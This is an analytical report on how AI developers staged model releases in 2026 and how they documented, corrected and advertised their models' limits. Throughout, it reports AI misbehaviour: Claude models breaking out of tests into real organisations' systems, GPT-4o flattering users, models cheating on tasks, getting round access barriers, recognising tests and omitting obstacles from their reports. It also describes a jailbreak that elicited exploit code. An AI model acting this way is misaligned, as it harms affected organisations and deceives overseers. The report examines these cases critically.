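The largest American developers now usually keep their leading models' weights private, so staged release mostly means widening access to a model on the developer's own service. In the 2026 cases, developers also used staged release to give people who defend computer systems a head start on attackers.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Google and Nvidia among the partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in industries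 such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and required each to meet its security standards before getting access.

The number of flaws found is good evidence that the model helped defenders find weaknesses, but weaker evidence that anyone was safer. Attackers can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck.

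Anthropic had made wider access depend on safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards it described as "robust enough for a general release". The 2 June post had called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Anthropic admitted that Fable's were stricter than ideal, so it may have decided to release the model with strong but imprecise ones. Even so, someone who planned around the 2 June statement would have expected a longer wait.

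Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June. They are two forms of the same model, as are their 5.1 successors. Fable's filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, redirect requests to Opus 4.8 if they involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic gave existing Glasswing partners Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and planned to give selected biologists a version with those safeguards but without the ones for biology and chemistry.

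Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average would mislead a biologist, because Anthropic had routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. A developer that publishes such a figure should also break it down by field.

Anthropic was more precise about the safeguards' strength. It reported that outsiders competing for rewards had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to give many kinds of forbidden help. It also said that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, and that preventing all such jailbreaks was probably impossible.

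Anthropic also planned to charge subscribers extra for Fable after 22 June, but only until it had more computing capacity, so the charge is not evidence that it doubted Fable's safety.

Google's limited stage for Gemini 4 Carbon was much shorter. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google released the model to a small group of cyber defenders on 28 October. With its safeguards off, Carbon had scored 88.2% on a test of finding real software flaws and 54.8% on a test of exploiting them. Google planned to widen access through Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which gives early access to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) notes that Google promised the model to everyone else "as soon as possible", but that wording doesn't specify what finding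 would have held it back. Carbon became widely available on 10 November, according to *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026).

Thirteen days is enough to find common faults and some rarer ones. If 500 defenders had each held 20 conversations a day, they would have produced 130,000 conversations, with a 73% chance that at least one showed a fault that occurs once in 100,000. But they would have learned little about faults that appear outside security work. The value of the thirteen days as a head start for defenders depends on how many flaws they repaired in that time.

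### When the US government pressed for limits

The American government sought the limits on two other releases, which makes them weaker evidence of the developers' own caution.

On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received an order to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

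Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Its earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had argued that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Comparing Fable with other models was reasonable, since a bypass adds little danger if the same help is easily available elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong interest in the result, and the comparison covered only the tasks in Amazon's report.

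Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic says government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted its controls on Fable on 30 June. Fable became available worldwide again the next day.

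A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model very quickly, but may have to withdraw it from all users if it can't tell them apart. Agreeing in advance on what justifies a withdrawal would also help. After the dispute, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a way to score jailbreaks by how much new ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. If Anthropic's comparison was right, Amazon's technique would score low on new ability.

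On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts their number at around 20. Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for officials to approve customers one by one. The government cleared a general release 12 days later, according to Techopedia, and OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July.

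In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. But it also gave two reasons of its own for a phased release: the model's large advance in ability, and uncertainty because benchmarks couldn't cover every way people might use it or combine it with other tools. GPT-5.6 Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers without producing a complete, working attack by itself, and OpenAI placed it below its highest cybersecurity threshold. Outsiders can't tell how narrow the release would have been without the government's request.

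OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards blocked misuse and whether they got in the way of ordinary work. The twenty government-approved organisations could answer part of the question about ordinary work, but they were poorly placed to test whether the safeguards blocked misuse because they were unlikely to attack them as a criminal would.

Because the preview was limited, few outsiders could check claims about the model. Just before the public launch, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) found that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI employees. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR had caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

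### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, so that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how the model celebrated one person's hunger when they pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement.

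OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to several changes that had each looked helpful. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and the launch process didn't test for it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the positive results despite the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

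A larger A/B test would not have helped. The fault was so common that a small group of users could easily have encountered it, but OpenAI was measuring approval, and people often approve of flattery. Testing with ten times as many users might have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI began the general rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night as a quick remedy and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollout was technically gradual, but it ended before OpenAI had recognised the problem. A developer learns little from releasing a model gradually unless it waits between steps to examine the results.

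OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when users respond well and the only warning is a tester's judgement. It also said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- give hands-on testing more weight
- sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations

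Most vague complaints from testers probably won't reveal a serious fault. But delaying an update for a week to investigate often does little harm compared with releasing a serious fault, so even a modest chance of finding one can justify the delay.

### The argument over iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. It argues that releasing a series of gradually improving models lets developers learn from real use while the rest of society adapts to the technology. The GPT-4o episode gives this argument some support. OpenAI saw more clearly how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. A fixed set of test questions could not have shown how people's habits were changing.

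Critics reply that this turns users into test subjects. The people who received the flattering GPT-4o had not volunteered to test it, and OpenAI, expecting the effects to be subtle, had not announced the update in advance. Asking for volunteers would answer the objection for those who volunteer, but not for people who don't use the model and lose money to a fraudster using it.

Limiting a model to a few partners avoids experimenting on the public, but it can favour large firms. Several of the world's richest companies could search their code with Mythos Preview two months before a small software company could use even the restricted Fable. Anthropic could reply that the repairs also protect the small company, because so many people use the large companies' products. It also later added hospitals, utilities and nonprofit groups as partners. But the small company still has to find the flaws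 in its own software, and attackers may turn to it once larger targets become harder to attack.

Another objection is that delaying a public release can make the eventual jump in capability larger. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the gravest danger comes from developers using a model internally to automate AI research. That danger remains if a developer withholds the model from the public but keeps using it to build a stronger successor. Outsiders also see the technology later and have less time to react to each advance, which leaves more power with the few who already have access. The post recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. About 15 weeks passed between the first internal use of a Mythos model and the release of Fable.

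The post concedes that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public release helps rivals speed up their own AI research. Its author is far from confident in the overall conclusion. Anthropic's experience supports the concern about large jumps in capability. The company normally takes some reassurance from the good behaviour of earlier models in use, but it gave this less weight for Mythos Preview because the model was so much more capable than Opus 4.6. This shows why a large jump is harder to assess, but not that delaying public release causes one. Anthropic also released better public models during those months, so the step up to Fable was smaller than it would have been from the models available in February.

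Developers could supply much of the missing evidence by reporting, for every serious fault, the stage at which someone first noticed it, how many people it had affected by then, and whether an earlier stage could have revealed it. OpenAI's case would be stronger if most of these faults appeared only in wide use and developers caught them before they did much harm. If pilots or simulations could have found most of them, the public bore a risk for little benefit. On this measure, the GPT-4o update supports the critics' view, because OpenAI could have tested for flattery and some of its testers had sensed a problem.

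Researchers could test whether early access unfairly protects large firms by comparing how quickly partners and other organisations repair serious flaws, and how often attackers exploit those flaws in each group. Partners may have better security teams, so this comparison could overstate how much the model helped them. A developer with more qualified applicants than places could address this by admitting applicants in random order and comparing those with access to those still waiting.

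If the claim about larger jumps is right, models released after a long delay should show more unexpected serious faults per million conversations than models released after a short one. But developers tend to hold back the models that worry them most, and those models might show more faults regardless of the delay's effect. A fairer test would compare models of similar ability that different developers released after different delays.

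## Writing limits into system cards and correcting them

Customers, researchers and officials who did not test a model depend largely on its system card to learn what the developer found. A developer can test carefully and still mislead them if the card omits how it ran a test, what it did not test, or how the result affected its decision. The developer may also discover an error in the card after publication, and readers will keep relying on it until the developer publishes a correction.

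### What a good entry contains

An entry about a model's limits should state the claim, the test, the conditions, the result with its margin of error, what the developer did not test, and the decision that followed. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes fairly close in its passage on the crop-protection exercise, which is relevant to the threshold for new weapons.

| Part | What Anthropic reported | How far it helps a reader |
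|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not cross the threshold for new weapons, with "some uncertainty" | "Some" could mean a 2% chance of being wrong or a 30% chance |
| Test | Five teams planned a crop's defence | Closer to expert work than exam questions are |
| Conditions | Each team had one biologist, a specialist in using language models, and 16 hours | Specific enough for someone else to run a similar exercise |
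| Result and margin | Two expert teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, but graders could not reliably tell their plans apart | Five teams are too few for a useful margin |
| Not tested | Whether the plans would work in a laboratory | Either kind of team might have failed there |
| Decision | Anthropic kept the wider biology filters on the general-use form | A cautious choice after a result so close to the threshold |

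The weak point is the step from this near-tie to the claim that the model falls short, for which Anthropic relied on the model's other weaknesses. To judge that step, a reader needs to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. A fuller entry could still be short:

> "We judge that Mythos 5.1 cannot yet replace the few experts needed to develop new biological weapons. We gave five biologists the model, help from specialists in using it, and 16 hours to plan a crop's defence against an engineered fungus. The two plant-disease experts scored slightly higher than the three generalists, but graders could not reliably tell their plans apart. Five teams are too few to estimate a margin of error. None of the biologists was a world-leading specialist, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. We are keeping the wider biology filters. We would change our judgement if generalists using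 the model matched world-leading specialists."

The condition in the last sentence is only an example, and Anthropic would have to choose its own. Once Anthropic published one, readers could compare the next model's results with it.

### What audits of the documents found

Most published test results come with far less detail. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined a public repository of test results with model catalogues and with benchmark descriptions that a language model had extracted from papers and websites. Their collection covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

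The researchers checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt and the maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, developers had provided none of these settings and outsiders had provided 16.6% of them. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score.

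The 96.5% figure is a strict measure, because a result that lacks one setting counts the same as a result that lacks them all. The researchers also collected the information automatically, so they may have missed some details that developers had published elsewhere. Even so, a reader who has only the score can easily misread it. For example, Reuel and colleagues trace a GPT-5 score of 0.994 "on MATH" to a result that the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced section of one version of that benchmark.

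Safety tests have had similar gaps. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, all three then settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

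No test in Google's document met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, even partly, and no test in Anthropic's met more than 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. None of the companies gave an example question, described its elicitation in full, or stated concretely what result would have disproved its conclusion. The crop exercise in the table above also lacks such a statement. The companies wrote their cards before the checklist existed, so a low score means that readers lacked information, not that a company broke a rule.

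Two of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. OpenAI used an easier format of a virology test than the one its maker, SecureBio, later recommended. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59% in the easier format, but in the harder one o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI named the format it used, but a reader who did not know it was easy would have missed o3's real improvement over o1.

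Developers also make claims about why a model is good. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) drew a random sample of 40 technical reports, balanced by year, from 64 that described models with published weights. Twenty-eight of them together contained 73 claims of something new in a model's design or training. For 19 of these claims, the developers trained versions with and without the new feature while keeping the model's size and data the same. For another 20, they made a comparison but changed other things at the same time, and for 34 they offered no comparison. Readers cannot tell a small improvement from luck without more than one training run, and only 4 of the 40 reports mentioned more than one.

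Two language models coded the claims for Türkoğlu, and a third chose the code where they differed. A program confirmed that every passage they quoted was in the report, but it could not check whether they had interpreted the passages correctly. The third model alone determined the codes for 33 of the 73 claims, so the count of 19 could easily be off by a few. Türkoğlu points out that an untested claim may still be true.

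The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a Stanford-led team, scores companies on how much they disclose about their AI models. For the December 2025 edition, the team checked whether 13 developers had disclosed each of 100 items about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The team had changed some of the items and added companies, so the drop does not measure how much the same developers' disclosure changed.

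These studies measure how much developers disclose, but none establishes that the disclosures are correct. A developer could report every setting for a test whose answer key was wrong. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the index's file on the company, lists the sources of Anthropic's model data as web crawling, its own products, licensing, human annotators, and other models. Readers have to trust Anthropic that this list is accurate. Complete documentation is still useful because it gives outsiders enough detail to find a mistake.

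### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

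SB 53 forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, but it does not require a margin of error or a stated level of confidence. A developer could break the law by writing that its model "cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" when its testers had only tried for an afternoon. Writing "our brief tests did not find this ability" would probably not break it. The ban does not apply to a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, so a developer can correct an honest mistake without admitting to a violation. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger companies, a small sum for a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic.

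The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. The code is more demanding than SB 53 about uncertainty. In the model report, a developer has to:

- explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model
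- describe how it ran and scored each relevant test and how it elicited the model's abilities
- include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each of those tests
- justify why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment
- state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold

The samples and the conditions would fill two of the gaps Reed and colleagues found in all three cards. Signatories also agree to update the report if they have reason to think their justification no longer holds. But the full report goes to regulators, and the public may see only a summary, so the code is less useful to a hospital or school deciding whether to trust a model.

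### Correcting a published claim

A small correction can change how a reader interprets a test. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. Six days later, it changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the description of one test. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the original wording implied that Anthropic had capped how much work the model could do. Earlier, in April, three days after publishing its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its staged attacks on its monitoring system had covered one key component, not the full system.

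Anthropic listed both changes, with their dates, at the front of the documents. The Opus 4.8 correction is more useful because it quotes the old wording beside the new, so anyone who has already relied on the card can see at once whether the change affects them.

Larger corrections are harder to make, because the developer may have to withdraw an explanation as well as a detail. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and reached another company's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, a week after starting, it disclosed the three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. On 9 September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that changed much of the original account:

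| What Anthropic wrote on 30 July | What it wrote on 9 September |
|---|---|
| It had found three incidents, the earliest from April | There were four, the earliest from January |
| They were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment | The models had also behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in a biased way |
| Claude believed that the real systems were part of a simulation | Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it |
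| The newest model stopped once it realised that its target was real, which gave grounds for cautious optimism | It may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most reruns |

Anthropic missed the fourth incident because the AI agent it used to find test runs that might have had internet access overlooked some of them. The company found the missing runs in August while gathering records for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The figure of 141,006 had therefore made the July search sound more complete than it was, since it didn't include those runs.

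Anthropic's next search covered about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is only weak evidence that the search works. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the 95% lower bound on the share of such incidents it finds is 47%. Even this bound assumes that Anthropic did not design the search around the incidents it already knew about.

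Anthropic based its claim about what Claude believed on the models' written reasoning. Greg Casar and 21 other members of the US Congress challenged this in a letter dated 10 August (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). They cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that models often leave out of their written reasoning what drives their behaviour. They asked whether the company had rerun the tests with changed evidence or examined the models' internals, and if not, why the written reasoning was enough.

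Anthropic later edited the record of the Claude Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model still took harmful actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also examined the model's internals and found weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed to be. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, had already begun to revise the company's account, blaming both poor operational security and the models' behaviour. In September the company conceded, "In retrospect, we should have avoided making such strong claims". It explained that it had limited its first analysis so that it could publish quickly.

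Anthropic was right to publish quickly, since the affected organisations and other developers needed to know. But it could have given the facts in July and left the cause open. A statement such as "The models wrote that they were in a simulation, and we have not yet tested whether they believed it" would have needed no correction. The optimism about the newest model was also premature because it was based on one run of one model, although Anthropic warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

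Corrections also have to reach people who read the original. On 3 August, Anthropic added a note to the July post to correct the name of an evaluation, but it published its revised explanation as a separate article. Readers who find the July post through a search or an old link need a prominent note at the top directing them to the later article.

### What members of Congress said was missing

Anthropic replied to the members' letter on 24 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and wrote that the company had not fully answered most of the 17 questions or released the logs. He listed several gaps:

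- how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether the company had told anyone
- which internal systems a compromised model could reach
- which dates, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether there had been other incidents
- whether anyone had warned the company or noticed odd activity before 23 July
- when staff must report an incident to the company's leaders, the people affected and the government

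The question about other incidents was justified, because Anthropic announced the fourth a week later. The September assessment also gave the results of the reruns, which Casar had complained were missing from the company's reply. He had also objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic has since reported that, in tests, the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. Outsiders still need the records to confirm this, and so far Anthropic has released only the one for Mythos 5.

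Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, partly addressed the first question. It described less serious cases, such as a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic told the agencies concerned. The company judged that the cases found so far had had minimal effect. Readers can't use these examples to work out how often such things happen, which was what the members of Congress had asked.

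Anthropic published the October cases outside its system cards and risk reports, as part of an effort to report more often on its models' behaviour. A system card comes out only with a new model, and Anthropic's February plan was to publish risk reports every three to six months. A developer that waited for the next risk report could leave a known error uncorrected for half a year.

### An omission that changed an earlier risk rating

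Anthropic's August 2026 risk report corrected a different kind of error. An earlier assessment had left out part of the company's operations. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had a gap from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic had not recorded this traffic for review either, so it had to examine the raw conversations to find out what had happened.

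Anthropic had another model check every message people sent, and that model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors were supposed to ask for dangerous help. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the risk to the public.

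The evidence supports that conclusion fairly well for the 62 conversations that staff read in full, but less well for the exercises. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged conversations, finding no harmful ones in that sample is compatible with as many as 34 among the 378, using the usual 95% bound. These conversations matter because Anthropic acknowledged that its vendors' vetting might not have kept out someone with bad intentions. The check also depends on how many dangerous messages the reviewing model failed to flag.

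The February risk report had not considered these platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low", revised from "very low". It also concluded that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. This is the right response to finding a serious omission by accident, because a developer should not only repair the fault but also become less confident in its other checks.

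The correction took much longer than the one about the cybersecurity incidents. The gap closed in April, but the public didn't learn of it until 14 August. In the meantime, Anthropic released several models, and anyone who relied on the February rating was using an assessment that had left out a route to misuse. Anthropic could have warned them sooner by adding a short dated note to the February document, even if it needed more time to study the conversations.

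### Length, redaction and the cost of candour

Adding detail to a system card makes it longer, so fewer people read it. The average card already takes roughly two hours to read. thezvi found Anthropic's 186-page August report hard to get through, but judged almost all of it meaningfully new. Shortening such documents would remove details specialists need to check the conclusions. Reuel and colleagues instead present the same records in two forms, one for researchers and one for policy readers. A developer could similarly open its card with a page or two that gives complete entries for the most important limits and notes what has changed since the last model.

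Extra pages also don't help if they contain only general warnings. Anthropic's August report has a section on ways its argument about misalignment could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. These points are specific enough for readers to look for evidence on them.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details, such as those that would help an attacker. They can still tell readers how much is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that they must take much of the argument on trust. SB 53 similarly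 requires developers that redact their published documents to describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why.

Redaction can also go too far. Anthropic had Claude review part of the August report against internal records, and published its criticisms. The Next Web reports that Claude judged one section more reassuring than the full record supported, and that it also judged that the company had removed an informative incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fixing these problems. Readers learned from the review about an omission they could not have found themselves, although a review by the developer's own model is no substitute for an independent one.

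A developer that discloses its faults may look worse than one that says nothing. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of the missing filters, and Reed and colleagues could not score companies that had published too little. Suppose two developers have each had ten similar incidents. One searches all its records and reports eight, while the other searches a tenth of its records and reports one. Anyone who ranks them by reported incidents will favor the developer that searched less. Readers can avoid this mistake if developers state how many records they searched and how reliably the search finds incidents.

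The evidence that candour has hurt Anthropic is mixed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that a public statement criticising the company's risk-taking appeared the day before its shares went on sale in November, and that more than 1,000 people have signed it. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, led that effort. The sale still raised more than $81 billion. thezvi, who is often critical of Anthropic, thought somewhat better of it after reading the August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected the company to admit them. Critics may also be objecting to what a developer did rather than to its disclosure, and disclosing a mistake should not protect the developer from that criticism.

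Requiring all developers to report incidents would reduce the advantage of staying silent, but California's SB 53 covers few incidents of this kind. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. To qualify, an incident must generally involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The cybersecurity incidents, as Anthropic described them, met none of these conditions, so the law probably did not require the company to report them. Developers that find similar incidents can still choose whether to disclose them.

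## Claims made to customers and investors

Most customers learn about a new model from a launch post, an advertisement or an executive's remark, and never open its system card. These short statements leave little room to explain the conditions under which a result was obtained. A reader can check a claim by looking for the same point in the system card.

### Three claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made the following claims when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

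| Claim | What OpenAI reports in the system card | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal test, Astra never tried to get round a refusal by Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands (launch post) | No attempts by Astra, against 5% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort | Supported |
| Astra produced unintended outcomes "89% less often" than GPT-5.6 Sol (sales post to businesses) | 82% less often without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, 63% less often with the policy users get by default | Supported with conditions |
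| Astra is the most intelligent and aligned model in the world (launch post) | Alignment results compared with those of OpenAI's own earlier models | Unsupported |

The Auto-review claim is justified because it is narrow. OpenAI built the test after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on the test. But the result does not prove that Astra respects limits in general. In a similar test with other barriers, such as an "access denied" error, Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute also gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond the intended targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

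The 89% reduction comes from a test of computer tasks, such as sharing a dashboard with colleagues, in which Astra had an unintended outcome in 2.4% of cases and Sol in 22.0%. OpenAI explains in the launch post that it ran this comparison without the protections customers normally have. With Auto-review switched on, the rates were 1.8% and 4.3%, a reduction of 58%. With the default confirmation policy, the card gives rates of 3.0% and 8.0%. A business that moves from Sol to Astra with the usual protections should therefore expect a reduction of about three-fifths on tasks like these, which OpenAI made deliberately hard. In the sales post, OpenAI said that confirmation and automated review improved both models' results, but not that they narrowed the gap between the models.

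The table in the launch post is evidence against describing Astra as "most intelligent". Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Astra led on many other tests, so the stronger model depends on which test a customer cares about. The post compares Astra's alignment with that of other companies' models only on the computer-use test, where Astra did better than three Claude models.

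In its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the card, OpenAI made the more modest claim that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Astra the company's "most aligned model ever", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Even these claims need a caveat. Apollo Research, which had three days to test Astra, thought its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI could have written, "Astra did better than our previous model on most of our alignment tests, but it often recognised tests and is harder to monitor."

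Other developers use superlatives too. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November under the heading "A new standard for professional work" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a finding from OpenAI's system card that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A manager who delegates a project to the model needs to know that at least as much as its benchmark scores. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) adds that early testers complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, and acknowledged that it could still improve the experience.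 The missed improvements may explain the loops, but OpenAI itself reported the problem of omitted obstacles.

### How claims come to say too much

A company can advertise a feature before it exists. In June 2024, Apple presented a version of its assistant Siri that would draw on a user's messages and calendar, then used the feature to advertise the iPhone 16. In March 2025, it postponed the feature and withdrew an advertisement that showed it. Buyers sued, and Apple agreed to settle for $250 million. Apple may have expected to finish in time, but people who bought the phone for the new Siri were relying on a prediction that it would.

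A demonstration can mislead even if the model produced every answer in it. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a man's hands and chat with him as he drew a duck and played rock, paper, scissors. Google had instead given the model still images and typed prompts, and the prompt for rock, paper, scissors included a hint that the man was playing a game. The video's description disclosed that Google had shortened the answers and reduced the delays, but a viewer could not have learned from this that the spoken conversation never took place.

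Advertising an exact accuracy figure implies that someone has measured it. Workado, a small company, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, which is little better than chance if half the texts are by people. According to the FTC, the underlying model's developers had trained it to classify academic writing, but Workado sold it for all kinds of text.

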